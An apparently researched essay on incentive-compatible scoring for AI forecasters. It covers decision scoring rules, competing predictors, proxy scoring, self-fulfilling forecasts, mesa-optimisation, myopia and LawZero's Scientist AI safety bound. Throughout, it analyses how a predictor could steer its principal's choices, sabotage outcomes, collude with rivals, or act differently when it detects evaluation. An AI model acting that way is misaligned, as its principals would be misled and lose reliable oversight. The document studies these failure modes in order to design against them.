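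Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how to get an honest number too. The principal sells the predictor shares in the project, and each extra share costs a little more than the one before. If each share pays $1 on success, a predictor that believes the chance is 0.5 keeps buying until the next share costs 50 cents, and so reveals its estimate. One price schedule of this kind pays the predictor

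**2ry − r²,**

where r is its forecast for the funded project and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The predictor in effect buys 2r shares for a total of r². If it believes the chance is p, it expects p² − (p − r)². An honest forecast therefore earns 0.25 if the foundation funds A and about 0.06 if it funds B. This payment equals the Brier score plus 1 for a success, which is the same bonus that removed the motive for sabotage in an earlier example.

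For a yes-or-no outcome, the principal can work out the odds from the expected value. With more than two outcomes, different odds can give the same expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in this case, apart from special cases, a payment that always makes it optimal to recommend the best option can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what its expected value is. It can't also strictly reward honesty about the risk of a particular disaster.

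| Option | Chance of being worth 0 | Chance of being worth 50 | Chance of being worth 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 50 |
| Z | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50 |

An honest predictor must expect the same payment for all three options. If it expected more for X than for Y, it would still recommend X when Y was worth very slightly more. But Z is an even mixture of X and Y. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecast of a mixture earns less than the average of honest forecasts of its parts, so no payment can meet both requirements. A foundation that pays for results therefore can't use the payment to find out whether it has funded a safe project or a gamble.

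### Adding a small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit when the principal knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some margin Δ. The principal rates outcomes from 0 to 1, and the predictor's reward is the rating plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. Steering the principal to an option that is easier to predict can raise the accuracy part of the reward by at most Δ, but it lowers the expected rating by more than Δ. The predictor therefore recommends the best option and forecasts its outcomes honestly. Boeken and colleagues suggest that such a margin may exist for a high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign.

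The method can fail if the principal overestimates the margin. Suppose one project will certainly earn a rating of 0.5, while another has a 0.52 chance of a rating of 1 and otherwise gets 0. The second project's expected rating is higher by 0.02. If the foundation sets Δ at 0.1 and uses a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest predictor expects a reward of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 from the safe project and 0.52 + 0.075 = 0.595 from the better one. The predictor therefore gains by getting the foundation to fund the safe project.

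Setting Δ at 0.01 fixes this, but as with a rare audit, the predictor gains very little from honesty even though honesty is optimal. At $1,000 per unit, a predictor that reported a 0.7 chance for the second project instead of 0.52 would lose only 32 cents on average.

### What paying for results requires

The principal has to decide how good each outcome is. This is easy if a project can only succeed or fail, but a hospital would have to weigh survival against pain, disability and cost. Hudson objects that stating one's values in full is often very difficult, and that an outcome can change the principal's values or its ability to report them.

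The principal can rate the one outcome that occurs instead of writing down its values in advance. But the predictor then gains from anything that raises the rating, so it might recommend the project whose staff write the most flattering reports.

Shares can reward honest advice even when the principal will learn something privately before it acts. In the earlier example, the board knew which of two situations its company was in. Dismissing the chief executive meant a share price of $60 instead of $40 in the first situation and $95 instead of $100 in the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer would have the predictor recommend an action for each situation and hold shares that pay out in each. A consultant with one share for each situation would recommend dismissal in the first and not in the second, for an average price of $80. The board can get this advice without first revealing what it knows,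 but it must be able to list the possible situations.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if several experts are paid this way and their information could point in any direction, no expert may profit from the project's failure, so the principal must forbid bets against it. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market would. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects to earn something. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's stake in advance, according to how much the principal would pay to learn what that expert knows.

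### Making predictors compete

Hudson's method doesn't require the principal to rate any outcome. The principal asks two or more predictors about every option, takes the option with the best forecast, and pays each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the Brier score, the first one expects

−(p − r₁)² − p(1 − p) − [−(p − r₂)² − p(1 − p)]

= (p − r₂)² − (p − r₁)².

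The loss from uncertainty, p(1 − p), is the same for both predictors, so it cancels. An easier question therefore gives neither predictor an advantage.

The principal also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main result, the principal believes the most favourable forecast given for each option. Projects A and B show how this rule and the payment work together.

Suppose both predictors report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The foundation would then fund B, and both predictors would expect a payment of zero. If one of them instead reports 0.5 for A, the foundation funds A, and that predictor expects to gain (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 from its rival.

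If both predictors instead report 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the foundation again funds B. One predictor can lower its forecast for B to 0.25 without changing the choice, because the foundation still believes the other's 0.6. The predictor that deviates expects to gain (0.6 − 0.25)², or about 0.12. In both cases, some predictor has a reason to stop lying. An equilibrium, in which neither predictor can gain by changing only its own report, requires that the foundation fund A and that both predictors forecast A honestly.

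The same argument applies to the intensive care example, where a lone predictor did best by exaggerating the danger of extra care. If two predictors both forecast a 95% chance of death with extra care, either could switch to the true 20%, get the patient treated, and beat its rival's score by an average of 0.75², or about 0.56.

The principal may find it hard to keep believing only the most favourable forecast when predictors disagree, because that means ignoring the others. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works for two predictors if the principal ranks options by expected value. With three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. Hudson shows that averaging still works if groups of predictors can act together, because those who know the truth can jointly profit from another's lie. It also works if the principal occasionally leaves a randomly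 chosen predictor out of the average. This randomises whom the principal believes, but in equilibrium the principal still always takes the best option.

Hudson also proves that, among rewards that treat all outcomes alike, only a zero-sum score of this form can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it, whatever the principal prefers. The principal may add to each predictor's reward an amount that depends only on the other predictors' reports. The theorem doesn't cover rewarding results, because that treats success and failure differently. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

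### Forecasts for the options nobody takes

Competition gives predictors no reason to lie about a rejected option, but it doesn't fully reward honesty either. It does limit how far they can safely lie. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of success and B a 0.45 chance. If one predictor reports zero for B, its rival can report 0.51, get B funded, and expect to gain 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. A predictor can safely understate B only down to about 0.40. If B's true chance were 0.25, a predictor could report anything from zero to 0.5 without risk, so the limit is useful mainly when the options have similar chances of success.

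A principal could reward honesty about every option by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes any lie risky. In practice, though, a tiny rounding difference between two honest predictors would make the principal choose the option they differed on, however bad it was.

If the principal is willing to choose partly at random, it can randomize only among options it finds acceptable. Hudson shows that competing predictors then forecast all of those options honestly. The principal therefore no longer has to give every option a chance of being chosen, and can rule out catastrophic ones.

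The principal must also describe its options in detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what they order there, for example by forecasting that they won't enjoy an expensive dish. Adding detail creates many more options, but the principal can split them into two halves, ask for forecasts about each, keep the better half and repeat. This finds the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons. If the predictor is good enough to guess the final choice, the principal needs only one comparison, between the guessed option and all the others.

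### Hudson's simulations

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks. Each round had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A separate, randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities. The principal valued some outcomes more than others and tended to choose actions with favorable forecasts. Training took account of how changing a forecast would shift the principal's choice, so the networks could easily learn to manipulate that choice.

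Networks trained on their own score steered the principal to predictable actions, which made them the most accurate of all on the actions it chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. The problem was self-reinforcing, because the worse a network's forecast for an action became, the more it gained by keeping the principal away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

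Networks trained to compete became more accurate across all the actions, and the principal's results kept improving. Hudson tried two versions of the competition. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competing against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as training that ignored the forecasts' influence on the choice. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly, and gave the principal better results. Its advantage was statistically significant over training that ignored the influence, but not over competition with an identical copy. Hudson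 suggests that when forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate forecaster gains if the principal chooses that action, which helps bring neglected actions back into use.

These results support the method but don't test its main promise, which is to work without random choices. The simulated principal chose partly at random, giving every action some chance, whereas the theorem is about a principal that always takes the best action. The results changed little when the principal chose only among actions of above-median value, or when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors.

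### Which outcomes should the forecast cover?

A principal that compares whole forecasts must first decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The company values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. If the forecast covers all four outcomes, keeping the old software is worth 7.6 and replacing it is worth 7.45. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company treats them as equally likely, keeping the software appears to be worth 7.1 and replacing it about 7.8. The company then replaces its software by mistake, even though the forecast is honest.

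Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment can reliably get a single predictor to provide the shortest list of outcomes that still leads to the right decision. Their solution again uses two predictors, one that proposes a list and another that may split any outcome on it into finer ones. If the split changes the decision, the second predictor receives a large reward at the first one's expense. The first predictor therefore leaves out only details that wouldn't change the decision.

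Researchers tried the idea of competitive scoring on language models that chose software tests for a judge, which used the results to decide which of two programs was better. A plain request to Claude Opus 5 produced nearly 14 tests on average. Prompts that described the competitive scoring led to fewer tests and more accurate judgements than prompts that asked in ordinary language for short, relevant lists, although no second model challenged the first in that experiment. When the researchers trained eight open models on the competitive scores, six learned to use fewer tests, and only one lost much accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether competition makes probability forecasts honest.

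### When competition fails

The cancellation works only if the predictors know the same things. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both A and B, and the foundation averages the forecasts. If the first predictor is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the foundation funds A and the first predictor expects a score of zero. If the first predictor instead reports 0.2 for A, the average for A falls to 0.35 and the foundation funds B. The first predictor then expects (0.25 − 0.5)² = 0.0625, which is what a lone predictor would gain by the same lie. A rival that knows nothing lowers the first predictor's score by the same amount whichever option the foundation funds, so it doesn't reduce the incentive to lie.

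Two copies of one AI system would share their knowledge. But a copy that expects the other to match any forecast it makes would expect a score of zero, whether or not its forecast is honest. Hudson leaves open what happens when predictors have different private information.

Under zero-sum scoring, two predictors can't raise their combined score by colluding, but they can still collude for other reasons. If both benefit from B being funded, they can agree to report 0.2 for A. At $1,000 per unit of score, either could earn $90 by breaking the agreement, so it can hold if B's funding is worth more than $90 to each of them.

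Competition can also make sabotage more rewarding. Suppose both predictors believe that the best project has a 0.7 chance of success. If one secretly makes failure certain and reports zero, while the other still reports 0.7, the saboteur gains 0.7² = 0.49. A lone predictor under the Brier score would gain only 0.21, the expected penalty it avoids by removing the uncertainty. Under competition, a predictor gains nothing by making an outcome easier for everyone to predict, but it does gain by causing an outcome that only it can foresee.

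### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues remove the loss from uncertainty without a second predictor. If the principal could subtract p(1 − p) from the expected Brier penalty, only (p − r)² would remain, and an honest predictor's expected penalty would be zero however uncertain the outcome. The principal doesn't know p, but it can estimate p(1 − p) if it makes the same choice several times.

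Suppose the foundation funds n projects of the same type, all with the same chance of success and the same forecast r. Let p̂ be the share that succeeds. The penalty is

**(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).**

The first part measures how far the forecast was from the results. Even a perfect forecast will usually miss by a little, because p̂ varies by chance. On average, this adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared gap, and the second part subtracts that amount. If the foundation uses several types of project, it averages these penalties, weighting each type by its share of the cases.

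The table shows two projects whose true chance of success is 0.5.

| Result | Probability | Penalty for reporting 0.5 | Penalty for reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| One succeeds | 1/2 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Both fail | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.04 |

With one project, the formula would divide by zero. A single success looks the same whether it was certain or lucky, so the foundation can't tell how uncertain the question was. Two projects are enough to make honesty optimal, though individual penalties then depend mostly on luck. If the honest forecast is 0.5, the typical random variation in the penalty falls from 0.25 with two projects to about 0.004 with 100.

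The method suits hospitals and traffic authorities, which face similar cases every day, but not a board that will replace its chief executive once. Grouping cases also requires care, since patients who receive the same treatment may have very different chances of recovery.

The method also works for some forecasts that change what they describe, as long as an accurate forecast exists. In an earlier example, publishing a forecast moved a project's chance of success from 0.7 a quarter of the way towards the forecast, and the best report under the Brier score was 0.8. With this method, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of zero, while reporting 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.075², or about 0.006. In the bank-run example, all three self-fulfilling forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) have an expected penalty of zero. The predictor no longer gains by forecasting 100%, but it also has no reason to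 prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

False forecasts about rejected options remain a serious weakness. If the predictor reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the foundation funds projects of type B, the worse option, and the expected penalty is zero, the same as for honesty. Any small outside interest could therefore be enough to make the predictor mislead the foundation. Giving every option some chance of being chosen would make honesty strictly better for the predictor. Unlike inverse-probability weighting, this method wouldn't require the principal to know those chances.

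Boeken and colleagues also assume that the predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that it knows B's success rate is 0.25 but thinks A's is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Its best forecast for A is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. It can avoid that penalty by steering the foundation to B. Subtracting the loss due to chance removes the advantage of options with less random outcomes, but the predictor still prefers options whose success rates it knows more precisely.

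### Forecasting what the principal will see

A principal can also score forecasts without using the outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a company choosing between two product lines. The manager has a rough indication of how good one of them is, such as the result of a small customer trial, and keeps it secret. Experts take turns forecasting what the manager's indication would be for each product. The manager scores the forecasts against the actual indication straight away, then combines their forecasts with the indication and chooses the better product.

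The experts' scores are settled before the manager chooses, so an expert can't gain by influencing the choice. The scores depend on a proxy rather than on how the product performs in the end. The proxy is something the principal can observe and that is correlated with what it wants to know.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the manager and the experts each receive a good-or-bad signal about one product, and each signal is correct two-thirds of the time. Suppose an expert initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad, then gets a good signal. The product now has a 2/3 chance of being good, so the chance that the manager also gets a good signal is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The expert reports 5/9, and a manager who knows how reliable the signals are can use that to calculate the 2/3 chance that the product is good.

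Three programs learned to forecast the manager's signal by trial and error, and a fourth learned to make the manager's choice. After about five million rounds, the manager chose a good product as often as an ideal decision-maker that could see every signal.

Scoring forecasts against the manager's signal rewards experts less for information than scoring them against the product's true quality. If the signal is about that product, an expert who raises the forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 expects to gain (1/18)², or about 0.003. Scoring against true quality would give (1/6)², or about 0.028, for the same information. The company would have to pay nine times as much per unit of score to give its experts the same reason to do research, and even more if the signal were less reliable.

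Experts also have no reason to reveal anything the proxy will miss. An engineer may know that a product will break after a year, but if the customer trial lasts a week, the engineer still does best by forecasting a good trial result. The company would pay for an accurate forecast of the trial and launch a bad product. The method therefore depends on a proxy that reflects all the information the principal wants from its experts.

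If the principal has no signal of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one expert a share of the profits in return for an honest signal, which the other experts then forecast. Another option is to ask two experts for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for agreeing blindly that is based on their answers to earlier questions. In both cases, the experts who supply the signal must not collude with those who forecast it, because they could agree on a false signal and a matching forecast.

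### Requirements and remaining loopholes

| Method | What the principal needs | What honest reports can earn a reward for | Manipulation still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for results | A rating of the outcome | The best option and its expected value | Making the outcome look better than it is |
| Results plus an accuracy bonus | A rating, and a known minimum gap between options | The best option and all its outcome probabilities | Steering to an easier option if the real gap is smaller |
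| Competing predictors | At least two predictors with the same knowledge | The best option and all its outcome probabilities | Cooperating over a shared outside interest, or secretly changing the outcome |
| Scoring only the error | Repeated outcomes of the same choice | The forecast for the chosen option | Lying about rejected options at no cost, or steering to better-understood ones |
| Forecasting a proxy | A secret, honest signal related to the outcome | The forecast of the signal | Colluding with whoever supplies the signal, or tampering with it |

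## Does a trained AI pursue its score in the way the theory assumes?

Every method in that table assumes a predictor that calculates which report has the highest expected reward and then makes that report. Training only adjusts the numbers inside a program until its reports score well, and programs that work in quite different ways can score well. The learning programs in the urn simulations, for example, found one false report that raised their expected reward but missed another that would have raised it just as much.

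### Recorded outcomes and live outcomes

In an earlier example, a project had a 0.7 chance of success, and publishing a forecast moved the real chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An accurate report of 0.7 had an expected Brier score of −0.21, and an exaggerated report of 0.8 scored slightly better, at −0.205. Whether a program learns to exaggerate depends on where its feedback comes from and how the training method uses it.

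If the program learns from a record of similar past projects, 70% of which succeeded, its reports can't change those outcomes. Reporting 0.8 scores worse on that record (−0.22) than reporting 0.7, so training pushes the forecast back to 0.7.

If the program publishes its forecasts and learns from the outcomes by trial and error, its forecasts drift up to 0.8. This is because when it happens to report a little more than 0.7, projects succeed a little more often and its average score rises. Nothing inside the program has to represent the investors or aim at influencing them.

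Live outcomes don't always have this effect. Some training methods treat each outcome as the correct answer and move the forecast towards it. If a program trained this way publishes 0.8, 72.5% of projects succeed, so its forecast moves towards 0.725, then towards 0.706, and eventually to 0.7. These methods don't compare the rewards for different reports, so the program doesn't learn that exaggerating earns a higher reward.

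| Feedback | Effect of reporting 0.8 | Where the forecast settles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Scores −0.22, against −0.21 for 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Live outcomes, treated as correct answers | Sees 72.5% succeed and moves down | 0.7 |
| Live outcomes, by trial and error | Scores −0.205, against −0.21 for 0.7 | 0.8 |

The middle method also has a weakness when several forecasts would make themselves true. In the bank-run example, it could settle on the harmful forecast of 90% only because it started nearby.

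Trial and error would also be slow here. A program that compared average scores would need about 17,000 scored tries of each report before the gap of 0.005 was twice its standard error. With a 1% chance of scoring, it would have to make about 1.7 million forecasts with each report. Training that calculates a forecast's effect directly, as in Hudson's simulations, doesn't need this comparison. A forecast with a stronger influence would also be easier to exploit.

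### Choosing between versions

Developers usually train several versions of a program and keep the best. Suppose each version learns only from records, but the company then runs them all on live questions and keeps the one with the smallest error. A version that happens to report 0.8 will tend to beat one that reports 0.7. The company's choice therefore rewards steering, even though neither version had any incentive to steer during training.

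Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest test, one action paid more immediately but reduced the learner's later rewards. Learners that considered only immediate reward, as intended, would always take that action. But when an outer training process copied the more successful learners and dropped the others, some began to give up immediate reward for higher rewards later. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, sometimes failed the test even without the outer process.

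They also simulated a service that recommends content, where strong versions of the outer process got better results by changing the users instead of only learning what they liked. As a remedy, they kept moving the learners between environments, so that a learner seldom benefited from changes it had caused. Trained this way, the programs passed the simple test. The experiments show that selection can reward steering, but they used small learners in artificial worlds, so they don't show how often this happens in a large language model.

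### Search inside the model

A program might also learn to perform optimisation itself. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger calls such a program a "mesa-optimiser". Its internal objective may differ from the one used in training, and he calls the problem of matching the two "inner alignment".

Recorded data can't show whether a forecaster searches over possible reports. One program might estimate the chance of success and report it. Another might make the same estimate, consider every possible report, and choose the one it expects to score highest. On past projects, both report 0.7. Once people read and react to the forecasts, a searching program that understands their reactions can switch to 0.8 before it receives any reward for a live forecast.

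Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a program. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that advanced imitation learners would cause human extinction, and find each implausible. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine taking over the learner for its own ends. However, their paper is about imitation learners, and a forecaster that learns from outcomes has a different objective.

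### Several policies with the same training score

Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that recorded data also cannot show what a program should do when its forecasts have effects, because no forecast in the record affected its own outcome.

They give an example in which forecasting an 80% chance of event A would make that forecast true, and so would forecasting a 30% chance. A program that maximises its expected score would choose 80%, which has an expected Brier score of −0.16 compared with −0.21 for 30%. A program that truthfully reports its estimates could give either forecast and would need some other way to choose. Both programs earn the same score in training, where the truthful report is always the best one.

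Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce the truthful program. Both programs have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximiser then has to calculate which report would score highest. This extra calculation achieves nothing in training, so a training process that favours simpler programs may leave it out.

Programs can also differ in what they do after making a forecast. One might maximize its expected score at the moment it reports, while another optimizes for its forecast turning out right. If the second program later gets a chance to influence the outcome, it will act to make its forecast come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Neither program can influence matches that are already over, so testing them on past matches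 can't tell them apart.

### Ignoring all consequences, or only later ones

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its forecast without taking into account any effect the forecast might have. They distinguish this from myopia, which means optimizing only for the score on the current question. A myopic oracle has no incentive to make later questions easier, but it may still influence the answer to the current one.

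In the project example, a consequence-blind predictor reports 0.7, while a myopic predictor that accounts for its influence reports 0.8. A predictor that optimises its total score across questions might misreport by much more. Suppose misreporting by 0.3 would get the foundation to ask next about ten projects with a 0.9 chance of success instead of ten with a 0.5 chance. This adds 0.09 to the expected penalty on the current question and removes 1.6 from the expected penalty on the next ten. The total penalty would be even lower if the predictor got the foundation to stop asking questions. If every score is positive, the predictor would instead benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions.

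This matters even for a counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody reads. It can forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer and still predict that people usually will. If it also aims to score well on later questions, it could distort its answers to influence which questions people ask.

Even a myopic predictor, which evaluates itself one question at a time, may manipulate if it treats its own choice as evidence about choices it makes elsewhere. It could tell a small lie on each question and accept a slightly worse score, because a policy of such lies would make all the questions easier.

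Even a consequence-blind predictor may predict that an identical machine is about to publish a forecast, without identifying that forecast as its own. To predict what people will do, it would have to predict that machine's forecast, which depends on another prediction of the same kind. This reasoning could end at a self-fulfilling forecast that nobody chose. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the predictor make its forecast as if people will read one from some simpler, fixed system instead, which ends the regress.

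A commenter on their post thought that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the two authors agreed that myopia was more likely than not under the training they describe, but said that nothing in training pushes towards it and that there was no way to guarantee it or test for it.

### What a rare trigger leaves open

When a principal scores only a few forecasts, there is less evidence to rule out unwanted policies. Suppose the foundation reviews 2% of its medical projects but only one in 10,000 of its defence projects, because the reviewers need security clearance. It trains a predictor on 5,000 forecasts of each kind. The foundation will review about 100 of the medical projects, and there is a 61% chance that it will review none of the defence projects.

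If no defence project triggers scoring during training, a predictor that is honest about medical projects but reports 0.99 for every defence project earns the same training score as one that is honest about both. The theorem from the first section still holds, since honesty has the higher expected score whenever the trigger probability is above zero. But training responds only to the scores the predictor receives, and it received none for defence projects.

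Inverse-probability weighting doesn't solve this. The weight for a defence review would be 10,000, but if no reviews took place, there would be no scores to multiply. If one did take place, its outcome would count as much as 200 medical ones, and the predictor might adjust far too strongly to it.

The gap arises only if the question contains clues about how likely the predictor is to be scored. If the foundation draws its reviews by a fair lottery after the forecast, two projects that look the same must get the same forecast, apart from any randomness in the program. A predictor that is honest about the reviewed projects is then honest about the others too. But a capable system might pick up cues the foundation didn't intend, such as a date, a style of wording or an unusually tidy set of documents. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which language models recognised that they were being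 evaluated and adjusted their behaviour.

Training may still be more likely to produce a predictor that is honest on every question, because such a predictor doesn't need a second policy for unscored questions. But this is an argument about which programs training tends to favour, and the scores provide no evidence for it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to design training that never rewards steering. The central component of its planned system, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of evidence.

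The first step is to prepare the evidence by recording measurements, proofs and computed results as facts, and almost everything else as statements that somebody made. For example, the predictor is told only that a certain group wrote, on a certain date, that the Earth is flat, and it has to find the best explanation for why they wrote it. The aim is for it to learn about people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

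The second step is consequence invariance, which means that training may penalise a forecast for differing from what the evidence supports, but never because of what happens, or might happen, after its release. This rules out trial and error on live outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their error in use. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

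Bengio and colleagues also state this requirement mathematically. If the starting assumptions treat two possible futures as equally likely, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss, then swapping them wherever they occur must not change how a consequence-invariant training process treats the predictor. A process that rewarded the predictor for bringing about heads would fail this requirement, because it would have to reward the swapped predictor for bringing about tails.

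They illustrate the idea with a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of moving right equals the predictor's forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the counter to position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever the counter was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because the probability it gives to "right" at position 3 must equal the probability it gives to "left" at position −3. This symmetry still allows it to steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

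Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but they don't require it of every predictor the process produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost always make some lopsided errors. They also say the requirement is hard to check by observing a system's behaviour, and that more work is needed to establish exactly how it relates to the informal rule against rewarding consequences.

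### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a path between two harmless points, from a random network with no coherent goals to an ideal observer whose only goal is to understand. The risk is that the network picks up other goals during training.

Bengio and colleagues try to bound that risk. In their design, the predictor also acts as a guard. Before an answer goes out, it estimates how much the release would raise the odds of some harm that the designers have named, and software withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. They call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guard would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing no answers at all. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

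**probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.**

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups of predictors with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any group. After training, the share in every group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over the groups. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

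The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with their own goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The 2026 paper gives an example in which a chatbot seriously harms 100 users by influencing each one over 100 turns of conversation. For this to happen, the guard would have to make the same kind of mistake 10,000 times. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

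But mistakes by one network are rarely independent. If 1% of equally accurate predictors shared a single blind spot that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if a network can vary widely in the directions that lead to harmful errors without changing its training error.

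For C, they argue that training doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors, because it gets no signal about consequences. Dangerous predictors would become concentrated only if danger happened to be linked to something training does respond to. They state this as a requirement and don't prove it for any real training process.

### Objections and replies

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises similar reasoning in arguments that AI is dangerous. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit its data, nearly every network would fail on new examples, and larger networks would do worse than smaller ones. In practice, networks do generalise, and wider ones usually generalise better. Counting the possible functions is therefore a poor guide to which one training will find. The same evidence also makes it harder to conclude that a system is safe because few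 of its possible versions are dangerous.

The 2026 theorem partly addresses this objection. It weights predictors by how often random initialisation produces them, rather than weighting every function equally, and C allows for training that favours some of them. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but it couldn't establish the claim even if it found none.

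Another objection is that a system can't work out the correct causal model of the world unless it acts or starts with causal assumptions. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes this argument about an earlier version of the proposal. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The answer was that such a system would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science.

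To steer people, the predictor has to know how they would react to each answer it might give. During training it faces questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, even one it wouldn't choose. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these questions remains an open problem. General knowledge about people may help, but it reveals little about how they would respond to a new and unusually trusted machine. Releasing some forecasts at random would provide better evidence, which could go into the data for a later training run.

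Repeated training runs could also bring selection back. If a company abandons designs whose forecasts do badly in use and keeps developing those that do well, it is again choosing between predictors by their live results, even though no single run rewards steering.

### What the bound leaves out

Even a perfect predictor might not be safe under this design, because the guard checks one answer at a time and many acceptable answers could add up to serious harm. If each answer may raise the natural logarithm of the odds of disaster by 0.01, then 1,000 answers whose effects add together could raise it by 10, turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the whole series of answers stays within the limit when the predictor is perfect.

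They also leave out harm from people who misuse honest forecasts, from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and from evidence selected to mislead. The argument covers a single predictor, so it doesn't settle what happens when several interact, or when developers build an agent on top of one. It also depends on separating facts from claims in the training data, and they haven't supplied a finished method for doing that.

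LawZero's public summary states that this training "does not produce a schemer", meaning a system that pursues hidden goals. The paper supports only the weaker claim that a dangerous predictor is unlikely if R and C are both small.

### Language models trained on outcomes

The argument does not cover existing language models, because Bengio and colleagues would start from a random network. LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing models to test more quickly whether honesty improves. Fine-tuning them loses the mathematical guarantees, according to the summary of podcaster Robert Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio.

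In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters on forecasting results, using questions from a prediction market and relevant news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and its probabilities became much better calibrated. In a trading simulation, its bets returned more than 10%.

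Although this was reinforcement learning, the outcomes were already settled, so no forecast could affect them. The experiment therefore belongs in the first row of the earlier table. It shows that training on scores can make a language model a better forecaster, but it couldn't show whether the model had learned to report its estimates or to maximise its score, since both lead to the same answers on settled questions.

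In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give an answer and state the probability that it was correct. The reward was one point for a correct answer plus the Brier score of the stated probability, which is also what Oesterheld and Conitzer's share scheme pays an adviser. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

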